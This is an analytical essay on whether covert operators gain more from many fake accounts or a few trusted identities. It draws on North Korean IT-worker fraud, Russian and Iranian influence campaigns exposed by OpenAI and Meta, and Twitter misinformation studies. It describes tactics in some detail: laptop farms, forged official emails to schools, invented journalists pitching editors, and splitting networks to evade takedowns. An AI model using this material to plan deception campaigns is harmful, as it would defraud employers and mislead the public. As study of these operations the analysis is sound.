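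OpenAI estimates that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Messages the scammers entered into ChatGPT suggest they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't check this, and scammers reporting to their bosses have reasons to exaggerate. The case is still better evidence of cooperation than most influence operations provide, because people sent money.

### Many names, each with a job

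North Korea's remote workers are a harder case for the model. They use hundreds of false names, yet they earn money slowly, through salaries, and need employers to trust them for months. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* says these schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024 for North Korea's weapons programmes. That is far more than any fake crowd described so far has earned.

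One group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote IT jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The jobs brought in more than $5 million, or roughly $60,000 per identity. American helpers kept the company laptops in their homes, known as laptop farms, and attached devices that let the workers control the laptops from abroad.

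A single trusted identity couldn't have done this. The flood-relief organiser can accept gifts from thousands of people under one name, but even a programmer with an excellent reputation can hold only so many jobs. The Justice Department says individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year. Even at that rate, it would take about 2,700 of them to bring in $800 million. They also can't build a reputation under their own names, because sanctions prevent US companies from hiring them.

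The workers are therefore better described as many separate trusted identities than as a crowd, because each name has to convince only one employer, or a few, and they don't need to seem numerous. Each stolen identity comes with a real person's history, and the worker adds to that history by doing the job.

An indictment in Georgia shows that an employer's trust can be worth much more than a salary. The Justice Department alleges that a North Korean using a stolen identity joined an Atlanta blockchain company in about December 2020, and that another joined a Serbian company in May 2021 as "Bryan Cho". Both gained access to company cryptocurrency after winning their employers' trust. "Cho" allegedly stole about $175,000 after nine months, and the worker at the Atlanta company about $740,000 after 15 months. "Cho" had also recommended a "Peter Xiao" to the Serbian company, which hired him without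 knowing that he and "Cho" were on the same team. These are allegations, and the four defendants remain at large.

The way the workers are organised fits the model fairly well. Investigators who find a laptop farm can seize every computer in the house, so a farm is a linked group. In June 2025, the FBI took about 137 laptops from 21 suspected farms, an average of six or seven each. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that agents searched more than 40 suspected farms in Texas in September 2026 and seized about 187 devices, an average of fewer than five each. Some farms have been larger. In the case with 80 stolen identities, at least five helpers hosted hundreds of computers between them.

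Because the laptop farms are small, a raid ends only a few of the operation's jobs. American courts have sentenced laptop farmers one or two at a time. When two men received 18 months each in separate cases, the Justice Department counted them as the seventh and eighth sentenced in five months. The schemes have also lasted for years. An Ohio indictment from October 2026 covers about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025. Each employer sees only its own staff, so it can't compare accounts the way a social media platform can.

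But separate farms may still share a supplier. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes Oleksandr Didenko, who rented and sold stolen identities through the website Upworksell. He managed as many as 871 identities and helped to run at least three laptop farms. If those identities had been independent except for their laptops' locations, groups of up to about 29 would have beaten a single identity in the model. But in May 2024 the US government seized the website and redirected its visitors to the FBI, which put at risk customers who might have had nothing else in common.

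Each name is also becoming more expensive to run. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* reports that the Ohio indictment describes a plan to hire an actor for an in-person job interview. One supposed employee submitted a note from a "psychologist" to avoid appearing on camera. The FBI says the workers now pay Americans who are short of money to attend video interviews, take urine tests and give fingerprints in their place. In the case with 80 stolen identities, the helpers received nearly $700,000 in total, about 14% of the revenue.

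CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI with the Texas raids, wrote in a blog post quoted by Help Net Security that laptop farms solve physical, financial and legal problems that the workers can't easily solve from abroad. AI doesn't remove these problems. A model could write the application and perhaps do much of the work, but someone still has to receive the laptop in person.

### Splitting up a campaign

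Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, tried to survive by constantly replacing its accounts. By late 2024 it was running huge numbers of crude ads on Facebook, mainly aimed at Germany, France and Israel, without trying to build personas or win followers. Meta says its systems usually block these ads before anyone sees them. Replacing accounts is of little use when that happens, however cheap it is, because ads that nobody sees can't influence anyone.

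The ads stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. They came back in March with Hungary as a new target, shortly before its election, and returned to France and Germany in late May. In the meantime, two organisations behind the campaign, the Social Design Agency and a state-linked body called ANO Dialog, were also running separate operations, with their own brands and audiences. Meta removed several of them, including these:

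| Organiser | Main targets | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency | The EU and Ukraine | 21 | About 1,300 |
| ANO Dialog | Armenia's June 2026 election | 51 | Up to 20,000 |
| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries | 144 | Up to 8,900 |

Meta attributes the change to years of pressure from defenders. That would fit the model, in which an operator who keeps losing a large linked network should divide it up. The organisers may also have had simpler reasons, such as new clients or an approaching election. They still kept the mass campaign going. The smaller operations won some followers, which the mass ads didn't try to do, but Meta doesn't report whether those followers voted differently or did anything else for the organisers.

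The operations weren't fully separate either. Meta found that Doppelganger and one of ANO Dialog's networks had outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar chains of redirected links to hide where their ads led. The Social Design Agency's ads also used redirects and limited which countries could see the destination, as Doppelganger had in 2023 and 2024. Sharing a contractor and tools across operations saves money, but it also helps investigators trace one group to the next. Twenty groups that shared nothing would need 20 sets of devices and payment methods, and perhaps 20 teams who had never worked together.

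## Is influence concentrated in a few trusted accounts?

The calculations for linked networks assumed that every account attracts the same amount of help, but real accounts differ enormously in how much they attract. If ten of an operator's 1,000 accounts bring in nearly all the help, the other 990 add little except the risk of discovery, and losing those ten does almost as much damage as losing all 1,000.

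Studies of Twitter have found extreme concentration, but this does not show that influence belongs to a few trusted accounts. A few accounts could send most of the material without anyone trusting them, and a few people could receive most of it no matter who sends it. For example, if one of the flood-relief strangers posts 200 appeals a day while each of the other 999 posts one a week, she sends 58% of the appeals, even if nobody believes her and the same dozen people see every one.

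### The people who share the most

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 0.1% of the registered voters in its panel shared nearly 80% of the links to fake news sites. The panel had more than 16,000 accounts (University at Buffalo, *On Twitter, ‘supersharers’ spread majority of fake news*, 2019), so 0.1% was about 16 people. The researchers counted a site as fake news if it lacked a news organisation's procedures for ensuring accuracy, so some of the articles may have been true.

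Sixteen people are too few to generalise about. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg) repeated the analysis with 664,391 registered voters who used Twitter during the 2020 election. The 2,107 people who shared the most links to fake news sites, 0.3% of the panel, accounted for 80% of the panel's total. The average "supersharer" posted 2.8 such links a day, compared with 0.01 for the panel as a whole.

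Supersharers, who are very active by definition, also had an audience. About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of them. Among the tenth of the panel with the most fake news in their feeds, 22% did. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. They also got more replies, retweets and quotes than other groups, relative to their follower numbers, though some of those replies may have come from critics. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues leave the effect on followers' attitudes and behaviour to future research.

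An operator might hope to copy the supersharers by automating 1,000 accounts. Researchers did once suspect that automation explained much of this activity. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* classified 33% of the most active spreaders of links to unreliable sites as bots, compared with 6% of everyone who shared such links. But Baribi-Bartov and colleagues put the share of bots among supersharers at no more than about 7%. Their average supersharer was 58 years old, and three-quarters of her posts were retweets, which she apparently made by hand. (59% of supersharers were women.)

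The two results don't necessarily conflict, because matching accounts to voter records leaves out most invented people. For the same reason, these panels of real citizens can't show how well a sockpuppet would do by behaving the same way. A program can easily retweet as often as a supersharer, but it doesn't start with her followers, some of whom may know her in person.

### The accounts whose posts others pass on

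DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and characterization of misinformation superspreaders on social media*, looked for accounts whose own posts others retweeted. They collected 2.4 million tweets from 2020 that linked to unreliable sites, and used the tweets from January and February to try to predict which accounts would earn the most retweets of such links from March to October.

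They ranked 47,012 accounts in four ways: by follower count, by the retweets each had already earned by linking to unreliable sites, by the probability that the account was a bot, and by a score adapted from the h-index, which is high for scholars who write many well-cited papers. An account's score is the largest number *f* for which at least *f* of its posts linking to unreliable sites have each earned at least *f* retweets. For example, three such posts with 10, 4 and 2 retweets give a score of 2, while a single post with 10,000 retweets gives only 1, so an account needs repeated success to score highly.

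The researchers then removed accounts from the top of each ranking and checked how many of the later retweets disappeared with them:

| Accounts ranked by | Share of later retweets lost with the top 10 accounts |
|---|---|
| Repeated success (the borrowed index) | 34.6% |
| Total retweets already earned | 34.3% |
| Number of followers | Almost none |
| Probability of being a bot | Very little (most remained even after removing 2,000) |
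| Best possible ranking, with hindsight | 38.1% |

Ten accounts out of hundreds of thousands received a third of the retweets. Follower counts did not identify them, presumably because many of the most-followed accounts had linked to an unreliable site only once or twice. But among 250 top superspreaders, those with more followers tended to get more retweets (a correlation of 0.42).

Of those 250 accounts, 128 had disappeared by the time the researchers looked them up, including 111 that Twitter had suspended. Most of the 104 accounts that the researchers could still classify were political, including anonymous partisans, well-known pundits and the official accounts of both main American parties. Another 19 belonged to media outlets or people connected with them, and 14 fell into a mixed group, mostly small influencers with a median of about 14,000 followers.

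Prominence may have helped these accounts avoid suspension. Twitter had verified 48 of the 250 (19%), but only 3% of the accounts it suspended were verified. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that the company was more lenient with prominent users. It may also have suspended unverified accounts more often because more of them were fake. Either way, prominence doesn't seem to have made these accounts more likely to be suspended, which is a point in favour of building up one identity.

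Two things make it hard to conclude that the top accounts caused all this sharing. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author, so an account that brought someone else's post to thousands of people would get no credit. The top accounts may also have been responding to their audience. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (2019) used statistical modelling to test whether leading accounts drove the activity of ordinary supporters or the reverse. It found that leading accounts spreading traditional centre and left-leaning news largely influenced the activity of Clinton supporters, whereas the activity of Trump supporters influenced the leading accounts spreading fake news.

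### Most people see very little of it

Exposure to fake news is about as concentrated as sharing it. Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of their panel accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources.

Exposure to the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign was also concentrated, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of exposures and 10% accounting for 98%. Researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before the election and collected the posts of every account they followed. They counted a post as an exposure if it could have appeared in a user's feed, whether or not the user read it. Some concentration is normal, but exposure to national news media was much less concentrated, with 1% of the same sample accounting for 24%. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

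The campaign's own accounts were just as unequal, with one per cent of them supplying 89% of the Russian content in these people's feeds. Twitter later listed 4,256 accounts belonging to the agency, so if the proportion held for that list, about 43 accounts supplied most of the content. Most people didn't follow even the successful accounts. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mainly by ordinary users, so the few successful personas depended on many real people to spread their posts.

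The researchers detected no effect on opinions or votes. Their best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. In the last month of the campaign, about four Russian posts a day competed with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians in the average respondent's feed.

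In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result for late 2017. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats twice, a month apart, and used data from Twitter to identify who had interacted with the agency's accounts. They found no effect of these interactions on six measures, including feelings about the other party, views on policy and the number of political accounts people followed.

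However, only 44 people in the main analysis had first interacted with the agency's accounts between the two surveys, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Bail and colleagues also used older and newer surveys to study 213 people who had interacted with the accounts at least once, 67 of them at least three times. They again found no effect, though these surveys measured only how liberal or conservative people considered themselves. Researchers did not randomly choose who saw the posts in either this study or the 2016 one.

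Bail and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have failed to polarise people because it mostly reached those who were already polarised. That audience is a poor target for changing opinions but might be a good one for seeking cooperation. A fundraiser would rather reach 1,000 people who already care about floods than 100,000 who don't. Both studies' results are evidence against using fake personas to change minds, but much weaker evidence about mobilising people who already agree, because neither study measured donations or rally attendance.

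Concentration also reduces the value of extra accounts. If 1,000 personas all attract the same few thousand enthusiasts, the operator pays for 1,000 accounts but reaches no more people than one account would.

### Six posts from one prompt

Comparing accounts is difficult when each one posts different material. OpenAI reported an accidental experiment that came closer to a fair comparison. In an operation it calls "Fish Food", someone linked to Rybar, a Russian-origin network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. It published figures for the most-seen and least-seen posts:

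| | Most-seen post | Least-seen post |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers in January 2026 | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per follower | About 0.25 | About 0.07 |

The same model wrote both posts from the same instructions, yet one got more than 2,600 times as many views. OpenAI infers that follower count probably mattered more than AI authorship. The smaller account's post got 57 views, so matching the larger account would take more than 2,600 such accounts, even if their audiences didn't overlap.

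Follower count may not fully explain the difference in views, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but 2,600 times as many views. Its followers may have been more active, or more of them may have been real people. An influential user may have shared the post, or X's ranking system may have favoured it. The wording could also have mattered, because the seven tweets came from one prompt but weren't identical.

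Six posts are too few to separate these explanations. Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, and without figures for the other four posts, it isn't clear that views rose steadily with followers. A proper test could have the same six accounts post dozens of batches, with tweets randomly assigned to accounts. Since a model wrote all six posts, the comparison also can't show whether human writing would have done better.

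OpenAI also doesn't report that anyone did anything because of the posts. An account can have 600,000 followers who read it for entertainment and would never send it money.

### The case for many ordinary accounts

Some researchers doubt that prominent people matter as much as marketers assume. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, simulated populations of 10,000 people deciding whether to adopt something new. In their basic model, each person adopts it once a large enough fraction of the people they listen to have. With a threshold of 18%, someone who listens to five others adopts as soon as one of them does, while someone who listens to six needs two.

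Watts and Dodds measured how far a change spread from a single adopter. In networks where the average person influenced three others, the most influential 10% of people, whom they called "influentials", each influenced about six. Yet changes started by influentials spread only slightly further on average than those started by average people. The makeup of the network mattered more. A large change required enough easily persuaded people with links to one another, and where a network had them, almost anyone could set one off. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends more on the wind and dry wood than on the spark.

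Influentials mattered more when Watts and Dodds made influence very unequal, so that the top person influenced 119 others. Under some conditions, changes that started with the top 10% then spread more than ten times as far as average. But 119 people is a tiny audience compared with an account's 600,000 followers. Watts and Dodds left out media personalities and popular bloggers because they were studying influence between acquaintances. Their simulations give reason to doubt that a well-connected neighbour can start a movement, but they don't show what a large broadcaster can do.

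*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) did include large broadcasters. The researchers tracked 74 million links that 1.6 million Twitter users posted over two months in 2009. Most links got no reposts. The researchers used data from each person's first month to predict how widely others would repost their links in the second. Only the person's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted them before improved the prediction. How often the person tweeted didn't help, which suggests that tweeting more doesn't by itself make people pass a post on.

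The predictions explained 98% of the variation between the averages of groups of similar users, but only 34% of the variation between individual users. People whose links spread widely usually had many followers and a record of reposts, but most people with those advantages still didn't achieve this. Bakshy and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a campaign over many people.

They also compared costs, using an invented price of one cent per follower for a sponsored tweet plus a fixed cost of finding and recruiting each person:

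*cost of one person = recruiting cost + $0.01 × followers*

In this example, each person costs one cent per follower plus a fixed recruiting cost. If recruiting is free, someone with 14 followers costs 14 cents and someone with 100,000 costs $1,000. In that case, the least influential users produced over 15 times as many reposts per dollar as the most influential. If recruiting costs $1,000 a person, the same two people cost $1,000.14 and $2,000, so it makes sense to pay for the larger audience. The most influential users became the best value only when recruiting cost about that much. At $100 a person, users of about average influence were still the best value.

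This result is more useful to someone who can recruit real supporters than to an operator with 1,000 personas. The ordinary users in this study already had followers, and a new persona has none. An operator can buy a code to verify a US account for about 26 cents, but still has to attract real people to the account. By contrast, the flood-relief organiser could ask 500 past donors to post about her next appeal, and each would reach a few friends who know them.

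The study also has limits that apply to any campaign. It was observational and measured reposts, not purchases or donations. Bakshy and colleagues warn that a marketer's message might spread differently from links that people choose for themselves.

### Activity, audience or trust?

Activity explains much of the concentration among people who share false news, but high activity doesn't guarantee an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes "Uncle Spam", an operation that posted a lot about American politics through invented personas. Most of its posts on X got few or no likes or reposts. Some of the accounts had thousands of followers, but these would be useful only if they were real people, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether they were.

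The size of the real audience seems to explain more. It fits the gap between the two Fish Food posts, and Bakshy and colleagues found two things that helped predict reposts, follower count and past reposts. DeVerna and colleagues also found that past reposts predicted success. People may repost an account often because they trust it, or because it is funny, posts at the right time or tells them what they already believe, and a record of reposts doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

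*One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that verified accounts made up less than 6% of those posting links to unreliable sites about vaccines, but received about 34% of the retweets. On average, a verified account received at least eight times as many retweets as an unverified one. But verified accounts probably also had many more followers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the badge or the reputation behind it.

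Signs of prestige don't seem to achieve much without an audience. The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that Meta removed after a tip from OpenAI, claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most posts promoting the institute still got few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

None of these studies measured trust directly. That would require showing the same request to similar people under a trusted name and an unfamiliar one, as the eBay postcard experiment did. Buyers in that experiment were willing to pay about 8% more under the established name, while one Fish Food post got more than 2,600 times as many views as the other. These figures measure different things, and trust could matter far more for a job offer than for a postcard. But they suggest that for small requests, an operator would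 usually gain more from a larger audience than from a better reputation.

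## What have recent operations won with many accounts and with few?

An operator with no audience can try to attract one or use one that somebody else already has. Two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, made extensive use of existing audiences. In "Bogus Bylines", operators in Iran invented seven journalists and got real news sites to publish their articles. In "Dark Clark", operators in Russia ran a research centre in Latin America through one invented woman and sent emails in the names of real officials.

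The table compares these two with three other operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026. Bogus Bylines has two rows because its operators also posted comments on social media.

| Operation | Identities | Method | What people did for the operators | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Seven invented journalists | Offering articles to news sites | About a dozen sites carried nearly 100 articles | Four |
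| Bogus Bylines, comments | An undisclosed number of accounts | AI-written comments | A few likes and replies, many from the operation's own accounts | Two |
| Dark Clark | One persona running a research centre, plus forged officials | Hiring researchers, tricking schools, spreading fake recordings | Researchers worked for the centre, at least one school held an event, and politicians commented | Five |
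| International Burke Institute | One fake institute and about a dozen Telegram channels | Copied research and AI-written promotion | Roughly 10,000 to 20,000 accounts followed each channel | Low Three |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Invented Americans from many backgrounds | Comments and images on several platforms | Nothing reported | Two |
| Tech and Tariffs | A network of probably fake accounts | Comments and images, mainly on X | Nothing reported | One |

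The ratings, which measure spread and not help, are OpenAI's.

### Seven journalists and about a dozen outlets

The invented journalists posed as Americans and other Westerners who covered foreign affairs. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write emails pitching them to editors. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Nearly 100 articles in that time is about 14 per journalist, or roughly one a month each.

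The outlets were small or medium-sized, though Middle East Monitor, a London site, has nearly two million Facebook followers. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that the site published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. With about five articles each, those authors may have started to look like regular contributors and earned a little trust of their own, in addition to reaching the site's readers. But the total of 100 overstates how many editors agreed to help, because one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and publish without staff review.

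Some outlets also gave the articles free promotion by sharing them on their own social media accounts. However, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* cites CNN's finding that none of the publications it identified appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation. The Category Four rating therefore reflects what editors did, and nobody has reported that a reader gave money, voted or campaigned because of an article.

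The operators also asked ChatGPT for comments that could pass as ordinary people's reactions to the coverage. CNA reports that the comments typically got likes, views and replies in single or double digits. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles Four and the comments Two.

This comparison is the closest to a fair one in the table, since the operators, the subject and the AI tool were the same. But the audiences differed, which was also the problem with comparing the two Fish Food posts. The articles appeared on sites that already had readers, while the commenting accounts probably had few followers. The result is good evidence for publishing where there is already an audience, but it doesn't show whether seven journalists did better than one would have, or worse than 70.

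An operation from before ChatGPT gives a rough check on the number of personas. The Social Science Research Council's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* describes a network of at least 19 fake personas that praised the United Arab Emirates and urged a tougher line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. One persona, "Raphael Badani", used photographs stolen from a startup founder's blog and claimed degrees from two Washington universities.

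| | Older network | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | At least 19 | 7 |
| Articles | More than 90 | Nearly 100 |
| Period | About a year | About 15 months |
| Outlets | 46 | About 12 |
| Articles per author | About 5 | About 14 |
| Articles per outlet | About 2 | About 8 |

The older network placed about as many articles without ChatGPT, which suggests that the number of willing editors limited both operations more than writing speed did. It had nearly three times as many authors and reached nearly four times as many outlets, so extra personas may help an operator approach more editors. With only two operations to compare, though, the difference in outlets could easily come from their subjects or how hard each one tried. AI may have helped more with the English than with speed. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years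 ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

The seven identities weren't very well disguised. One journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran and X showed his account there connecting through an app for West Asia. An editor who looked him up could have seen both details.

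The articles didn't all come down at once after the operation was exposed, either. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* reports that Middle East Monitor removed the articles and began reviewing how it handles submissions. Daily Kos left its posts up. Each outlet makes its own decision, so a single takedown can't remove articles spread across a dozen outlets, as it can 1,000 accounts on Facebook.

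### A persona with a payroll

Dark Clark takes its name from "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Under Clark's name, the operators hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman (*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

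OpenAI concluded that the centre's staff didn't know they were working for Russians. It inferred that the Russians ran the centre, rather than just observing it or working for it, because they discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire in internal reports.

This counts as a lot of cooperation under the definition used in this comparison. Trained people did skilled work for an operator they had never met, and regional experts gave them interviews. The salaries probably explain most of this. Someone taking a job with an unfamiliar organisation needs to believe that it's respectable and will pay, and regular wages soon show that it will pay. Money allowed the operator to employ people through a persona with no past. Extra personas would have added little, because the staff needed only one boss.

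It's less clear what the operators gained from the research. Its official subject had little to do with Ukraine, which the wider operation was trying to discredit. The centre may have been building credibility for later use, although that is a guess. OpenAI compared it to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency, so the method is older than the AI tools.

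OpenAI rated the operation Category Five because of evidence that it had led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The best-documented reaction came from a forged email that didn't involve Mia Clark, so the rating doesn't show that the centre was effective.

### What a forged email can borrow

The operators said in internal reports that they had created an email address that seemed to belong to the education authority in Lima, Peru. They used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and many Poles revile him.

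Some schools apparently did as the email asked and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed Bandera supporters from entering the country.

The school trusted its education authority, the journalists had a real event to report, and the politician responded to the news, so none of them had to trust an invented person. Once a school had held the event, the operators no longer had to lie about whether it had happened and only had to hide who had arranged it. A thousand social media accounts claiming that Peruvian schools were celebrating Bandera would have had no such event to point to.

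Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a similar trick in Ecuador. The operators claimed that another forged address had persuaded schools to hold ceremonies swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, former head of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found Ecuadorian news coverage that matched this account, along with a denial from the education ministry.

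Impersonating a trusted organisation can work on the first day, but it probably won't work for long. If one head teacher had phoned the education authority in Lima, officials there could have warned every other school. If the flood-relief organiser sent her appeal in the name of the Red Cross, she might raise a great deal in the first week, and nothing once the Red Cross noticed. Of the three quantities that decide how much help an identity wins, impersonation raises the share of people who help but reduces the number of weeks the identity can survive, so it suits a single request better than a long relationship.

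Some of the operation's other results were reactions from opponents. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators spread a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to warn that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which shows that officials thought the rumour had spread far enough to need an answer.

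The operators' own claims need even more caution. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. They also took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology, a Russian network descended from the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch behind the Internet Research Agency. OpenAI couldn't determine whether Politology also ran Dark Clark, so the claim might equally have been true or an attempt to impress a superior.

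### An institute with famous names and few readers

The limited success of the International Burke Institute suggests that a convincing institution is not enough. It called itself an "expert community" based in Israel, and its website had a street address, country reports and a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably. Its list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article on migration, copied from a policy institute, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science.

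Fortune (2026) found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. One woman on the list didn't know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. The institute has rejected the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank.

As well as getting few views for its posts, the institute had few subscribers to its official accounts. Compared with Mia Clark's centre, it had borrowed prestige without getting much help from the people whose prestige it was. Chomsky's name on a list doesn't bring in Chomsky's readers unless Chomsky tells them about it. The research centre had real staff who could call experts and write something new. (OpenAI did find signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it couldn't tell how they were connected to the Russian operators.)

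The institute may also have been too new to judge. Fortune found nothing published on its website before October 2025, and OpenAI exposed it the following August. OpenAI was more concerned about what the operators could have used the institute for later than about the audience it had reached. But the research centre isn't known to have had many readers either, so the two cases don't show that hiring real researchers attracts an audience.

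The same operators did better with simpler identities. One of them made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the US, France, Poland and Turkey, and the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A dozen channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, probably with little overlap between countries. They managed this despite some careless work, such as the promise of "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy" in the profile of "American Observer", which posed as an American outlet.

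In this operation, a dozen plain channels drew more followers than one prestigious institute, which counts against putting all the effort into a single impressive name. But each channel was a lasting identity with its own followers, so the result isn't evidence for using a crowd of fake strangers. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the followers were real people, or whether any of them did more than follow.

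### What the crowds got

The two operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 both relied on invented members of the public. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who prompted in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds in posts that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. The users in the other operation, Tech and Tariffs, criticised American tariffs and were connected to a network of probably fake accounts, which also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

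OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Most of the Tech and Tariffs posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no real account with a large following that had passed on the claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs Category One. CyberScoop reports that the two operations were rated One and Two, so the data-centre campaign was presumably rated Two, which fits an operation that posted on several platforms without spreading.

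The data-centre campaign may have had little to add because it copied a popular complaint. Many Americans were already worried about electricity prices, and the experiments on group size suggest that a few more accounts repeating that worry would have made little difference. The campaign's effect is also nearly impossible to measure, because any growth in opposition could have come from the real opponents.

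Some much larger crowds of fake accounts have instead been meant to silence critics. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but according to CyberScoop, the user's prompts weeks later indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The user also uploaded reports describing many other operations meant to silence critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI thinks the wider effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models.

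A harassment operation doesn't need cooperation in the usual sense. If 1,000 accounts insult a dissident until he stops posting, they have succeeded even if nobody trusts them or shares their messages, though the operation would rate very low on the Breakout Scale. In June, OpenAI described accounts that asked its model for insults to post at the team of Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. Crowds of fake accounts may be much better suited to intimidation than to asking for help, since a target who gets 1,000 hostile messages has to deal with them even if he knows that most of the senders are fake.

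Continued government spending on crowds of fake accounts is weak evidence that they work, because a large crowd produces numbers that are easy to report. In Bogus Bylines, the operators' internal reports used a misleading calculation of their impact on social media, and OpenAI suspects they wanted to look more effective than they were. OpenAI couldn't identify the operators but thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client. Such a firm might keep posting comments that hardly anyone reads because they fill a monthly report.

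### Why these cases can't settle the question

OpenAI has concluded from its investigations that operations that place stories in established media tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this pattern is based on 30 operations over two and a half years. Johnson notes that few of the operations OpenAI has tracked rate above a Two.

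The scale itself may explain part of this pattern, because an operation that plants articles can reach Category Four as soon as its method works at all. But it can't explain all of it, because comments with fewer than 100 views are a failure by any measure.

Nobody knows how many emails the seven fake journalists sent. To take two hypothetical numbers, 200 pitches for 100 published articles would be a 50% success rate and make an invented journalist a remarkably good way to get published, while 10,000 pitches would be a 1% rate, which looks more like spam. The known cases will tend to be the successful ones, because fake journalists whom every editor rejected would have no published articles for investigators to find. But failed comments usually stay visible on a public page, where researchers can count how few people liked them.

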